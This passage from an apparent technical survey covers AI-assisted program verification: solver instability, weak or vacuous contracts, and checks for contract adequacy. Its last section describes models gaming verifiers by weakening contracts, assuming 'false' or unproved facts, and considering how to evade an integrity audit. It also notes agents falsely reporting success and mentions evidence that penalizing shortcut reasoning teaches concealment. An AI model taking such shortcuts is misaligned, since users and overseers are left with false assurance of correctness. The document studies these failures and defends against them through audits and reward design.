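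If weakening the invariant doesn't work, restating it can. Let U be the part of #S that the loop has already moved, so that #S = U o S and T = Reverse(U) o #T. Each pass adds x to the back of U, which is the case the definition of Reverse covers, and when the loop ends, U is all of #S. The proof no longer needs the theorem, but the programmer has to keep track of U in the annotations. Finding this invariant also takes more insight than adding a standard theorem about strings.

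The failed VC is little help in choosing between these repairs. Zaccai points out in *Refuting Untrue Verification Conditions* that RESOLVE's tools timed out on false VCs instead of refuting them. A bug and a missing theorem could therefore look the same. Zaccai proposed a tool that would search for small counterexamples. It would find none for `Flip_onto`, which would at least suggest that the code is correct.

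### RESOLVE's small prover

The RESOLVE group designs its specifications and mathematics to try to prevent these failures. In Smith and colleagues' approach, programmers write the invariants, mathematicians prove the library theorems, and an automatic prover only has to apply those theorems to VCs. A separate proof checker goes through the mathematicians' proofs line by line, so these proofs can be as hard as necessary. Smith and colleagues imagine, for example, code whose correctness depends on Fermat's Last Theorem.

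The library keeps each theory's theorems in one file and their proofs in another, much as a programming library separates its interface from its code. RESOLVE describes stacks, queues and lists all as strings, so a theorem about `Reverse` needs only one proof to apply to all three.

The classroom prover that Kabbani and colleagues describe has two main parts. One tracks which expressions are equal, so that from a = b it can conclude f(a) = f(b). The other matches library theorems against the expressions in the VC. The prover relies on specifications written so that instances of known theorems are enough for a proof. If those theorems are missing, as in the students' end-user assignment, the prover can't make up for their absence.

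Kirschenbaum, Adcock and colleagues (2009) asked in the subtitle of *Verifying Component-Based Software* whether this work was deep mathematics or simple bookkeeping. Kabbani and colleagues cite them to support the view that proofs of verification conditions (VCs) are mostly "obvious" if the software is well designed. In *Engineering Specifications and Mathematics for Verified Software*, Smith (2013) tested a minimal prover on benchmark components and also concluded that it could handle such VCs easily. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, the VCs on which provers fail also tend to be obvious to mathematicians.

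This evidence comes from people working on RESOLVE, who used components designed for the purpose. The reasoning may also be circular, since anyone can blame a hard verification condition on poorly engineered software.

In *Sundance* (November 2026), Shah, Jones and colleagues describe an SMT solver they built on similar principles. It supports equality reasoning, triggers and linear arithmetic, but not nonlinear arithmetic, and has 13,612 lines of code, against 519,367 for Z3. They tested it on VCs from other people's projects in Verus, Dafny and F* (another language with a built-in verifier), leaving out the 3% to 9% that used features it doesn't support. The table gives the share of VCs solved within 60 seconds. "With proofs" means the solver also writes out a proof that another program can check.

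| VCs from | Sundance, with proofs | Z3, with proofs | Z3, without proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus (new projects) | 90.2% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Dafny | 73.7% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| F* | 56.7% | 97.7% | 97.8% |

The comparison favors Z3, because developers had already reworked every VC until Z3 could prove it. Even so, Sundance solved three quarters of the new Verus VCs within one second. Most VCs in real projects seem to be routine by the time they reach the solver, partly because people have already put the hard steps into lemmas and assertions. The remaining VCs still matter, because the verifier rejects a program if even one VC fails.

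### Proof instability

A proof can also fail after an edit that doesn't change its meaning. Renaming a variable or moving a lemma may make the solver search in a different order, and a VC that took a second may then time out. People in the field call this *proof instability*. The developers of Komodo, a verified security monitor, called it "the most frustrating recurring problem".

Zhou and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in *Mariposa*. They took 17,043 VCs, in the form the solver receives them, from six finished projects and made variants of each in three ways:

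- shuffling the order of the assumptions
- renaming the symbols
- changing the solver's random seed

They ran 60 variants of each kind with a limit of 60 seconds. They called a VC stable if the solver proved at least 95% of the variants, unsolvable if it proved less than 5%, and unstable if the result fell in between. They used statistical tests to set aside unclear cases and a further check to exclude VCs that were merely close to the time limit.

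With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the verification conditions (VCs) were unstable. The Dafny version of Komodo had the highest rate, 5.0%, while a version of Komodo in a decidable logic had only 0.5%. The decidable version has fewer features, but the Dafny version's rate was still 4.3% after Zhou and colleagues excluded VCs for a major feature that the decidable version lacks.

These small percentages matter because a project needs all its proofs to pass. The Dafny version of Komodo had 103 unstable VCs. If each failed 5% of the time, the lowest rate that counts as unstable, and they failed independently, the chance that all 103 would pass would be 0.95¹⁰³, or about 0.5%.

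Raising the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds made more VCs solvable but barely reduced the share of unstable ones. Newer solvers didn't reliably help either. Between two versions of Z3 released less than a year apart, 285 stable VCs became unstable. Zhou and colleagues traced 192 of these to two small changes in how Z3 sorts the parts of an "or".

A later paper, *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attributes 78% of the instability in existing sets of VCs to irrelevant facts that the verifier sends along with the VC, and introduces a tool that filters them out. This supports the RESOLVE group's earlier choice to keep the list of givens short, which it made for efficiency and readability.

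In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci and colleagues examined 11 unstable verification conditions by hand. They traced six to bugs in Z3, two to bad settings and three to misunderstandings about triggers. They conclude that most instability is a fixable engineering problem. They didn't choose the 11 systematically, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but their later work on depth limits gives the conclusion better support.

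That work concerns how Z3 counts depth. Verifiers can make a fact count as several steps if it creates many new terms. Suppose the earlier example had another fact that leads from f(0) straight to f(2) but counts as three steps. The solver can also reach f(2) in two ordinary steps. Z3 used the depth of whichever route it found first, so with a limit of three, the search order decided whether it could go on to f(3).

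Since version 5.0, Z3 has kept the smaller depth. "Unknown" results fell from 489 to 29 on 5,500 variants of 55 VCs from *Mariposa*'s most persistently unstable group, but timeouts only fell from 1,813 to 1,779.

Other remedies work outside the solver. In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues diagnose and repair individual unstable proofs. Amrollahi and colleagues (2025) rewrite each formula into a standard form before solving it, so that renaming and reordering make less difference. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) summarizes this method and notes that a perfect standard form would be very hard to compute.

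Evans and colleagues also measured running times on 60,000 variants of formulas and found that the times varied more, relative to their average, for harder formulas. The formulas came from bug-finding tools and a solver competition, not from programs with contracts. If contract verifiers behave the same way, instability will be worst on the hardest VCs, where a model most needs clear feedback.

### What a repair loop does with a false rejection

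A repair loop responds to every unproved verification condition by changing something, even when the code and annotations are correct and the prover just failed to find a proof. If the model is allowed to edit the code as well as the invariant, it may rewrite a correct program. Each needless change uses up a round, and when the rounds run out, the system rejects a program that should have passed, as happened with some of Loopy's programs.

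Instability also makes successes misleading. If the model adds a useless assertion and the VC then passes because the solver searched in a different order, the loop records the assertion as the repair. A system that keeps lessons from earlier attempts may then repeat it elsewhere. *Mariposa* probably understates how often this could happen, because it measured finished projects whose developers had already fixed the worst proofs, while a repair loop works on unfinished projects.

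A simple precaution is to rerun a failed verification condition (VC) in a few equivalent variants before asking the model to change anything. One success is enough, because a proof of an equivalent formula also proves the original. If a true VC passes in 60% of its variants, three independent variants will all fail only 6.4% of the time. The variants should include shuffled assumptions as well as new random seeds. In the Dafny version of Komodo, 37% of the unstable VCs showed instability only when the assumptions were shuffled, and 4% only when the seed changed.

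Rerunning the verifier gets a program accepted, but the proof may still break when someone upgrades the solver. A team can keep the old version and miss bug fixes, or it can reject proofs that pass in only some variants. Rejecting those proofs excludes more correct programs at first but leaves fewer failures for later, when the maintainer may not understand a proof that a model wrote.

### Searching for a proof and checking one

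In a proof assistant such as Lean or Coq, the author names the theorem about `Reverse` that `Flip_onto` requires at the point where the proof uses it, so the checker doesn't have to find it. Consistently renaming a variable doesn't affect a finished proof. Proofs can still break when the library changes, and many authors use commands that search for steps, which brings back some of the unpredictability.

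Undecidability also limits proofs written out by the author. Checking a proof is mechanical, but someone still has to find it, and some true statements have no proof. The author takes over work from the solver, but a failed proof now gives an error at a particular step, which is easier to act on than a timeout.

The methods also differ in what people have to trust. With a proof assistant, they mainly have to trust its small checker. Shah and colleagues note that program verifiers don't check solvers' proofs, so a bug anywhere in Z3's half a million lines could in principle make the verifier accept a false VC. Having Z3 produce proofs can hurt its performance, as the drop from 98.0% to 66.5% on the Dafny VCs shows.

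Sundance looks for a proof automatically, as Z3 does, but writes one out for every verification condition it accepts. Shah and colleagues ran a separate checker on all these proofs, and every check succeeded except one that timed out. Their checker can pass individual steps to other SMT solvers, so it doesn't entirely remove the need to trust a solver.

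## Contracts that are missing, weak or wrong

Checking the solver's proof removes most of the doubt about the solver, but the proof still shows only that the code meets its contract. If the contract requires too little, a wrong program can pass, and the verifier reports success just as it would for a correct one. Unlike a weak prover, a weak contract produces no error message that somebody could investigate.

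### Two tests for a contract

*Contract adequacy* is the degree to which a contract permits all the intended behaviour and nothing else. To make this precise, treat an operation's behaviour as a set of pairs, each with an input and an acceptable output. Let I be the set of pairs that people want, and C the set that the contract allows. An adequate contract has C = I, and a contract can miss this in two ways:

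- **Too strong:** C leaves out an intended pair. Correct code may fail to verify, or callers with real inputs can't use the operation.
- **Too weak:** C includes an unintended pair. Wrong code may pass.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and calls a contract "complete" if it accepts every intended pair and "sound" if it rejects every unintended one. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) swaps the two meanings, so it is safer to avoid both words.

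Take an operation that returns the maximum of a list. In Dafny, an adequate contract is short:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
    requires |nums| > 0
    ensures r in nums
    ensures forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= r
```

The list must not be empty, the result must be one of its entries, and no entry may be larger. Each row below changes this contract and gives wrong code that then passes:

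| Contract | Code that passes | Result for [5, 7, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| no postcondition | return 0 | 0 |
| only r ≥ 0 as postcondition | return 0 | 0 |
| only `r in nums` as postcondition | return the first entry | 5 |
| full postcondition, but the list must be in ascending order | return the last entry | 3 |
| full postcondition, but the length must be more than 0 and less than 1 | return 0 | 0 |

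The postcondition r ≥ 0 is both too strong and too weak. For the list [−4, −2], the right answer is −2, which violates the postcondition. A correct program therefore fails to verify, while `return 0` passes. A repair loop that couldn't change this contract would steer a model away from the right code.

The contract for sorted lists excludes most real inputs. If the calling code is also verified, Dafny reports an error at any call with an unsorted list, but unverified code can pass in [5, 7, 3] and get 3 back.

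The limit in the last row may be a typo. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the precondition is contradictory and the verifier accepts any body, even one that divides by zero. This is called a *vacuous* proof. The verifier could never prove the precondition at a call from verified code, so the first such call would expose the mistake. If only unverified code calls the operation, no call is checked and the mistake can go unnoticed.

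*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives an example of a contradiction that is harder to spot. The operation `Find` looks for a value in a sequence between two positions, and its postcondition says that the returned position is strictly between them. When a caller passes 0 and 1, no such position exists, so the postcondition is false. The caller may still assume it, so Dafny proves that the entry found in the sequence 42, 43 is 45. `Find` had no body yet, and its author had marked the contract to be taken on trust. Verifying a body would have exposed the mistake, since no code can return a position that doesn't exist.

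### Accepted programs with little to prove

At least one published way of generating verified code mostly produces programs with no postcondition at all. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula described in 2025. A model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler turns it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem:

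| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to a named specification predicate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

A specification predicate is a named true-or-false statement, such as `MaxCorrect`, that the author keeps in a separate specification file. The check behind the last row looks for at least one postcondition that mentions a predicate or function from that file. It only reads the program's text, which takes less than ten milliseconds.

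For the 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs with no postcondition, Dafny still proved that the code terminates and doesn't, for example, use an index out of range. These proofs are useful, but they don't establish that the code returns the right answer. According to the published counts, 106 of the 1,625 accepted programs failed HumanEval's ordinary tests, and at least 355 failed a more thorough version of them.

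The low percentages are probably due more to the prompt than to the model. The original prompt contained a worked example with no postcondition. The example's main program listed expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Claude copied this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues object to summarizing such a pipeline by its acceptance rate, but they don't consider the pipeline itself defective. They tested only one model and didn't try a prompt that asked for postconditions, so these figures don't show how often Claude would have written good ones if asked.

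The 1.9% also doesn't measure how many contracts are meaningful. The full contract for `Max` above would fail the check because it states its postconditions directly instead of naming a predicate, while a contract that names an always-true predicate would pass. The 5.3% is more informative, since a program with no postcondition has no proof that its result is right.

Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than those without (80.2% against 94.2% on HumanEval), and the other two sets showed the same pattern. Writing a contract may have made the code worse, or the model may have written more postconditions for harder problems. Vempaty and colleagues draw no causal conclusion.

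They then tested their own pipeline by using it to produce Rust. The pipeline rejects any operation whose postcondition doesn't name a specification predicate. On a Rust version of MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts were fully verified, but 124 of those (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts were fully verified, but 229 of those (14.8%) failed hidden tests.

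Such a failure may come from a weak contract, an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, a mistake in the code that feeds in the test data, a wrong expected answer, or a timeout. The totals don't separate these causes.

In the same experiment, 1,316 of the 1,545 verified LeetCode programs passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then checked the contracts of these programs directly, and only 535 contracts (40.7%) passed. Some of the failures may be harmless, because the check requires a precondition equivalent to the reference and so rejects one that admits more inputs. But a contract that is too weak becomes a problem when somebody later changes the code and relies on the verifier to catch mistakes.

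### How good model-written contracts are

Even when given the finished code, a model often writes a poor contract. *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) gives an example in Java. The method `changeCase` swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. The model's contract passed verification, but its postcondition required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter. Turning "b" into "Q" would satisfy it, and so would any result for a capital letter. The precondition also excluded digits and exclamation marks, which the code handles correctly.

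Misu and colleagues built a test called Spec-Harness to measure how common this is. It takes an input with its correct output, replaces the method's body with statements that assign those values, and uses the verifier to check whether the postcondition holds. It then repeats the check with an altered output, for instance by adding to a number or deleting an array entry. A good postcondition holds for the correct outputs and fails for the altered ones. Spec-Harness tests preconditions in a similar way, using valid and invalid inputs.

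Misu and colleagues call a contract "meaningfully verified" if it passes the verifier, accepts at least half of the correct outputs and rejects at least half of the altered ones. Most contracts fell short of even this lenient standard. On 120 Java methods, SpecGen, a system that prompts a language model, scored 54% for verified contracts but 24% for meaningfully verified ones. Houdini scored 86% and 2% on the same methods, and 54% and zero on a second set of 662.

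Houdini, which took its candidate clauses from templates, did badly on contracts, although the same algorithm works well for loop invariants. For a loop invariant, the verification condition at loop exit checks whether the surviving clauses are strong enough. Contracts have no equivalent check, so Houdini can finish with a few trivial clauses and still count as a success.

The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced meaningfully verified results for 50% of the smaller set, and no model reached 11% on the larger one. When Misu and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-4o its Spec-Harness results and up to three rounds of revision, it beat the best optimized prompts by 5 points on the smaller set and 12 on the larger.

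The contracts in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* look much better. Three models each received 303 C functions in three versions, one with the intended behaviour in English and two with formal contracts, and produced 2,727 outputs in total. Human raters compared each output's contract with the behaviour described in the input and judged 87% equivalent, 5% stronger, 4% weaker and 3% different in some other way. Only 31.4% of the outputs verified, so failed proofs were far more common here than contracts that didn't match the described behaviour.

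The models had different tasks in the two studies. In two thirds of the VeriFast cases, the model already had a formal contract and only had to preserve it, and 97% of those contracts were equivalent or stronger. When the model worked from English, 83% were, and these cases produced 114 of the 116 weakened contracts. In the Java study, the models had to work out the contract from the code alone, with the method's name replaced by `solve`.

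Preserving a contract also doesn't make it adequate. One VeriFast function, `append_tail`, adds a value to the end of a linked list. Its reference contract requires a list without cycles and guarantees that the result is a list without cycles. A function that returned the list unchanged would satisfy this contract. The contract is meant to rule out memory errors, so a model that reproduces it perfectly still hasn't specified that the function appends anything.

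Writing a full contract from an English problem statement is harder. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote an adequate contract for 57.2% of VeriContest's 1,006 competition problems, while its code passed the tests for 97.5%. When Agarwal and colleagues gave agents tools, sample tests and feedback on a similar set of 581 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% and GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8%.

Failure to understand the problem explains only a small part of this gap. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong contract, and the same model solved 153 of them in Python. Xie and colleagues favour the explanation that models have seen far more code than contracts in training. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but these results give no reason to assume that a model that writes good code also writes good contracts.

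### Running the postcondition on good and bad outputs

A verifier treats a postcondition as a logical statement, but many postconditions can also be run as programs. Post2Exe, which Xie and colleagues built for VeriContest, converts Verus postconditions into executable code. For example, it turns "no entry is larger than r" into a loop over the list that returns true or false. It then runs this code on input-output pairs. For the input [5, 7, 3], a good postcondition for `Max` returns true for the output 7 and false for 0, while the weak postcondition r ≥ 0 returns true for both.

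The method depends on the quality of the bad outputs. Xie and colleagues asked a model for five subtly broken versions of each program and recorded the wrong outputs these produced. They generated more bad outputs by making small automatic edits to the code, such as swapping an operator, and by altering correct outputs directly. Each problem had on average about 246 good pairs and 2,255 bad ones.

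Post2Exe found 60 contracts that accepted a bad output, even though human experts had already reviewed them. One was for a program that should return the first and last positions of a value in a sorted array, or −1 for both if the value is absent. The contract did not rule out other negative numbers, so it accepted −9 and −8. Tests by Faria and colleagues found nearly the same gap in a contract written by Claude Opus 4.5.

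Post2Exe could convert 854 of the 1,006 postconditions. The others used features it doesn't support, such as a "for all" with no limit on its range, so two reviewers checked those by hand and found 13 more that were too weak. In one problem, the program must return two numbers if a solution exists and an empty list otherwise. The contract constrained only the two-number answers, so code that always returned an empty list would have passed. The reviewers disagreed about this contract at first. Across the project, 132 contracts (13.1%) needed correcting.

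The conversion fails on 5% of the easy LeetCode problems and 18% of the hard ones, where help is most needed. Problems with several right answers are also difficult, because an altered output may be right too. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) notes that the September 2026 version of the benchmark sets aside 61 problems that need their own judging program, and these have no test suites. Testing also can't rule out that a contract is wrong for an output nobody tried.

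Agarwal and colleagues used bad examples written by people on Codeforces, a programming competition site where contestants can submit inputs designed to break each other's solutions. These "hacks" supply both invalid inputs, which a precondition should exclude, and wrong outputs from real programs. GPT-5.3 Codex appeared to succeed on 76.6% of the problems when the tests included only cases that a contract should accept. Adding cases that a contract should reject lowered this to 57.8%.

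Asking a model to judge the contracts is less reliable than running these tests, though easier. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own contracts, it approved 49 of 191 that had failed at least one of the tests.

### Changing the code and verifying again

If someone changes what the code does and it still verifies, the contract is too weak to rule out the new behaviour. Suppose the contract for `Max` guarantees only `r in nums`, and the code keeps the larger of two entries at each step. Reversing the comparison makes the code return the minimum, which is also in `nums`, so the contract allows it.

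This is mutation testing with a verifier in place of a test suite. A change that passes doesn't always reveal a weak contract. For example, changing > to ≥ leaves the maximum the same, so it should pass. The verifier can also reject a change that the contract allows. If the loop has an invariant that r is at least as large as every entry so far, the version that returns the minimum fails on the invariant, even if it satisfies the contract. Running the changed program and checking the postcondition on its outputs avoids this problem, because that check doesn't use the annotations.

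Mutating a contract, for example by deleting a condition, can show which conditions are needed. If the proof still succeeds without a precondition, the code doesn't need it, and the contract may be excluding inputs for no reason. Deleting a postcondition reveals less, because it only makes the operation's own proof easier. But if a caller's proof then fails, that caller relied on the postcondition.

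### Finding out which facts a proof used

Every mutation costs another run of the verifier. Tomb and Joshi get much of the same information from a single proof. When an SMT solver refutes the negation of a VC, it can also report an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the statements that is already contradictory. Tomb and Joshi attach a label to each statement of the program and its contract, and then look for labels missing from the core. They call a labelled element "covered" if it appears there. A missing label has a different meaning in each part of the program:

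| What the proof didn't use | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| a postcondition or assertion that it was supposed to prove | the assumptions contradict each other, and the proof is vacuous |
| a precondition | the code doesn't need it |
| an assignment | no requirement depends on it, or it can never run |

The precondition of the `Max` contract is contradictory on its own, because no array has a length strictly between 0 and 1. The solver doesn't use the postcondition, so Dafny can warn that the proof rests on contradictory assumptions. Tomb and Joshi give another example, a binary search that requires a sorted array but has no postcondition. Dafny only has to prove that the indices stay in range, which is true for unsorted arrays too. The analysis reports the precondition as unnecessary, and the `return` statements are unconstrained.

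The analysis misses wrong code that satisfies a weak contract. If the postcondition is r ≥ 0 and the code returns 0, the proof uses both. The only warning will probably be that the code doesn't need a non-empty list, a hint that is easy to ignore. The solver may also include more facts in the core than the proof needs, which can hide a gap.

The analysis can also make the opposite error and mark an assertion as unnecessary although the proof fails without it. This can happen when the assertion is in the program only because it contains a term that matches a trigger and so makes the solver use some other fact.

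Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on four large Dafny projects, three of them public code from Amazon Web Services or Dafny's own library. It increased total verification time by 20% to 73%, mostly because of a few hard VCs, and it made some proofs fail that had passed before. Most of its 707 warnings concerned redundant assumptions or assertions, and 31 were for deliberate proofs by contradiction. The most serious problem it found was a contradiction in the background facts that Dafny adds to every program, which caused 69 warnings in one project. The developers have since fixed it.

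An older method, called smoke testing, inserts the assertion `false` at various points and reports any that the verifier can prove. On the one project where Tomb and Joshi could compare the two methods, smoke testing took longer and gave 2,897 warnings, compared with 78 from the newer method.

### Comparing the contract with the code

Ordinary verification shows that the code's output is always one that the contract allows. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, add a check in the other direction, that the contract allows no output except the code's. Their example is a `Max` for two integers a and b whose postcondition guarantees only that the result is at least a. The check has three steps:

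1. Take an arbitrary value m that satisfies the postcondition, so m ≥ a.
2. Call `Max(a, b)`.
3. Assert that the result equals m.

Dafny can't prove the assertion. With a = 2 and b = 4, the code returns 4, but the postcondition also allows m to be 3. If the postcondition also required the result to be at least b and equal to one of the two numbers, only one value would be possible and the assertion would hold.

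Many contracts in published benchmarks fail this check. The share that passed was 76.2% for DafnySynthesis, 61.3% for CloverBench and 43.1% for DafnyBench. DafnyBench's contracts were never meant to describe the code completely. When a model verifies 92.7% of the benchmark's programs, it has in many cases proved only part of what the code does.

Some contracts fail the check without having a real gap. To repair a contract for swapping the first and last entries of an array, Zeng and colleagues added a guarantee that the array's length stays the same. Dafny arrays can't change length, so the guarantee adds nothing for a real caller. The check also fails any operation with several acceptable answers, such as one that may return any position where a value occurs.

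A worse problem is that the code and the contract can agree and both be wrong. A `Max` function that returns the minimum passes if its contract also describes the minimum. Zeng and colleagues saw something like this with GPT-5. With four attempts per problem, it had the highest rate of matching code and contracts on their new problems, at 2.65%, but many of those solutions had simplified the task and didn't do what the user had asked for.

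### Intentions that nobody wrote down

All these checks compare the contract with something that already exists, such as the code, a set of tests or a description. Two people can have different intentions that fit this material equally well. Any check based on it then gives the same result for both people, although the contract can be right for at most one of them.

"Return the maximum of a list" leaves such a gap because it doesn't cover the empty list. The contract at the start of this section excludes empty lists. Another contract might require the code to return 0 for them, and a third might require the smallest storable integer. If no test uses an empty list, running the postcondition finds nothing wrong with any of the three contracts. All three can also pass proof coverage and the equivalence check if the code does what its contract requires. If one model writes the code, the contract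 and the tests, the same unexamined choice may appear in all of them.

Contracts written from English descriptions can easily be weak or wrong. In the VeriFast study, raters disagreed more than 275 times about contracts that models had written from English, mostly because the descriptions were ambiguous. Their overall agreement on contracts was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

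Contracts are unusually easy to write for competition problems, because the organizers have already written programs that check which inputs are valid and which answers are correct. Other software seldom comes with such programs, so somebody has to ask the person who wanted the software what inputs it should accept and what results it should give.

Zeng and colleagues propose translating the finished contract back into English and showing it to the user. A user who reads "the list must not be empty" can object, even if they had never thought about empty lists. But when Grok 4 translated contracts this way, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 83% of the translations correct, so a user might sometimes approve a sentence that doesn't match the contract Dafny checks.

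## Shortcuts past the proof, and training that penalizes them

After a user has approved a contract, a model can return a program that verifies against a different one. It can also keep the contract but tell the verifier to accept part of the proof without checking it. Either way, the verifier reports success, but the user doesn't have the proof they wanted. This matters most when developers train a model to satisfy a verifier, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward, and a shortcut can earn it as easily as a proof.

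### Changing the contract or assuming the proof

A model can make a contract easier to meet by weakening a postcondition or strengthening a precondition. `return 0` satisfied some of the weak `Max` contracts in the previous section.

The model can also leave the contract alone and assume what it should prove. Verification languages generally have a statement that adds a fact to a proof without checking it, and ways to mark a lemma as an axiom or an operation's contract as trusted. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) describes added assumptions as a common form of cheating in Verus and gives an example. The function checks whether every number in a list is below a limit. Its loop needs an invariant about the numbers checked so far, but the model didn't write one. Instead, after the loop, it added an assumption that every number is below the limit, and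 Verus accepted the program.

These features have legitimate uses. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) explains that programmers use them to state facts about hardware, libraries and the environment, which lie outside the verified code. If a program calls a library that nobody has verified, the verifier can't check the library's contract, so the programmer has to mark it as trusted. A ban on all assumptions would therefore rule out many valid programs. A checker should instead reject the assumptions that the model added to the task.

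### The integrity audit

An *integrity audit*, separate from the prover, checks for both shortcuts. It compares the contract in the finished program with the frozen one and looks for unproved assumptions that the task didn't supply. A program must pass both the audit and the verifier.

The comparison shouldn't reject harmless edits. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the parsed clauses instead of the text, so a model can reformat the contract or reorder independent clauses. The program fails if the model adds, drops, weakens or strengthens a clause. In one of their tests, Strelbytska and colleagues prevent any such changes by having the model return only the body of the proof, which their software puts back into the original file.

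It is harder to be sure of finding every assumption, because the search relies on a list of forbidden features, and an assumption may appear under another name. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their check depends on how complete its list is. Proof assistants can report every axiom a finished proof depends on, so an audit can list the permitted axioms and reject any proof that uses others. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) accepts a Lean proof only if it uses no axioms beyond three standard ones. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) checks proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, against a similar list.

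The audit also has to run where the model can't interfere with it. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) runs the audit in a separate process, so that nothing an agent has done to its own Rocq session can affect the result. *RAIN* (2026) checks the files and ignores the agent's closing message. This is sensible because agents sometimes report success on unfinished tasks.

### A score for unfinished proofs

Ma and Zhang's group, at UC Berkeley and Amazon Web Services, built an audit like this into reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

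The simplest score is 1 if the program verifies and 0 if it doesn't. This works badly when most attempts fail, because the training compares attempts at the same task, eight at a time for the largest model, and the comparison provides no training signal if they all score 0. Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit based on which verification conditions failed.

They sort VCs into five categories: postconditions, preconditions at calls, safety (such as array bounds), loop invariants and termination. For a category c, let N be the number of VCs that the task requires and e the number of failures that the verifier reports. The share that passes is

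r = max(0, N − e) / N

The *obligation ratio* Ω is the weighted average of these shares over the categories that the task uses:

Ω = (sum of w × r) / (sum of w)

When the model writes the code as well as the proof, the weight w is 1 for postconditions, 0.5 for preconditions and safety, and 0.25 for invariants and termination. Suppose a task has three postcondition VCs, of which one fails, and two safety VCs, which both pass. Then

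Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.78

Ma and colleagues take the counts N from the task and fix them before the first attempt, so a model gets no credit for adding the loop invariant `true`, which always passes the entry and preservation checks. The model would get credit for it if they counted the VCs of the submitted program instead.

The score s of a submission combines this ratio with the audit:

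s = Ω − A − 3P + 2V

Here A is 1 if the program fails the comparison with the frozen contract, P is 1 if it assumes a VC, and V is 1 if it verifies and passes the audit. Otherwise they are 0. For a program that the verifier accepts with Ω = 1, the scores are:

| Program | Score s |
|---|---|
| honest proof | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| altered contract | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| assumed VC | 1 − 3 = −2 |

The unfinished program with Ω = 0.78, which takes no shortcut, scores higher than either program that does. A model that never submits anything gets −1.5, which is still higher than the score for assuming a VC. Without the penalty for not submitting, a model likely to score near zero might have stopped submitting.

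One logged attempt scored below −2. The task included an operation that takes x and y, with y − x > 2, and must return a whole number z with x < z² < y. For x = 4 and y = 8 there is no such number, because 2² is 4 and 3² is 9. The model worked this out and then assumed `false`, from which anything can be proved, so Dafny accepted the program. The submission was also missing a method from the original file, so it failed both checks and scored 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. In its next turn, the model considered whether a different assumption would get past the audit, but it reached the length limit before submitting anything.

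The right answer to that task was that the contract is impossible to meet, but the training environment provided no way to report this. In *TLA-Verus*, the model may claim that a property is false. A second model session then checks the claim, since the model could otherwise use it to avoid a hard proof. In one run, the first model claimed that a protocol could elect two leaders in the same term. The second session found that the first step of the counterexample was impossible, and the first model then proved the property. The proof also exposed a fault in the protocol's specification, which never let a node become leader in a cluster of two or more nodes.

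Ma and colleagues score only the submitted program, not the model's reasoning. They cite earlier evidence that penalizing a model for reasoning about a shortcut teaches it to hide that reasoning.

### Four turns on one loop

In annotation repair, the code is frozen too, and the model writes only the proof annotations. Here invariants get a weight of 1 and postconditions a weight of 0.5. In one episode, the method returns a flag `b` that should be true if a given key occurs exactly once in an array. Its loop keeps a running count of the occurrences in `keyCount` and sets `b` to true when the count is 1 and to false otherwise.

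1. The model wrote invariants that included `keyCount` ≤ 1. This is false once the key has occurred twice, so preservation failed, and so did the postcondition. Ω was 0.33.
2. It replaced that bound with the statement that b is true exactly when `keyCount` is 1. The invariants passed, but the postcondition still failed. Ω was 0.67.
3. It asserted after the loop that `keyCount` is the number of occurrences in the whole array. Dafny couldn't prove this, but it assumes an assertion after reporting it as failed, so the postcondition passed. Ω was 1.0.
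4. It asserted that the first i entries are now the whole array, `a[..i] == a[..]`. The program verified and scored 3.

Pass-or-fail grading would have given the first three attempts the same score. DafnyPro includes the missing fact, which is about whole arrays, in its list of proof strategies.

The ratio Ω can reach 1.0 before the program verifies. This happened in the third attempt because the model had added the failed assertion itself, and the fixed counts didn't include it. In another episode on the same method, the model reached 1.0 in its second turn and then used up its remaining turns without completing the proof.

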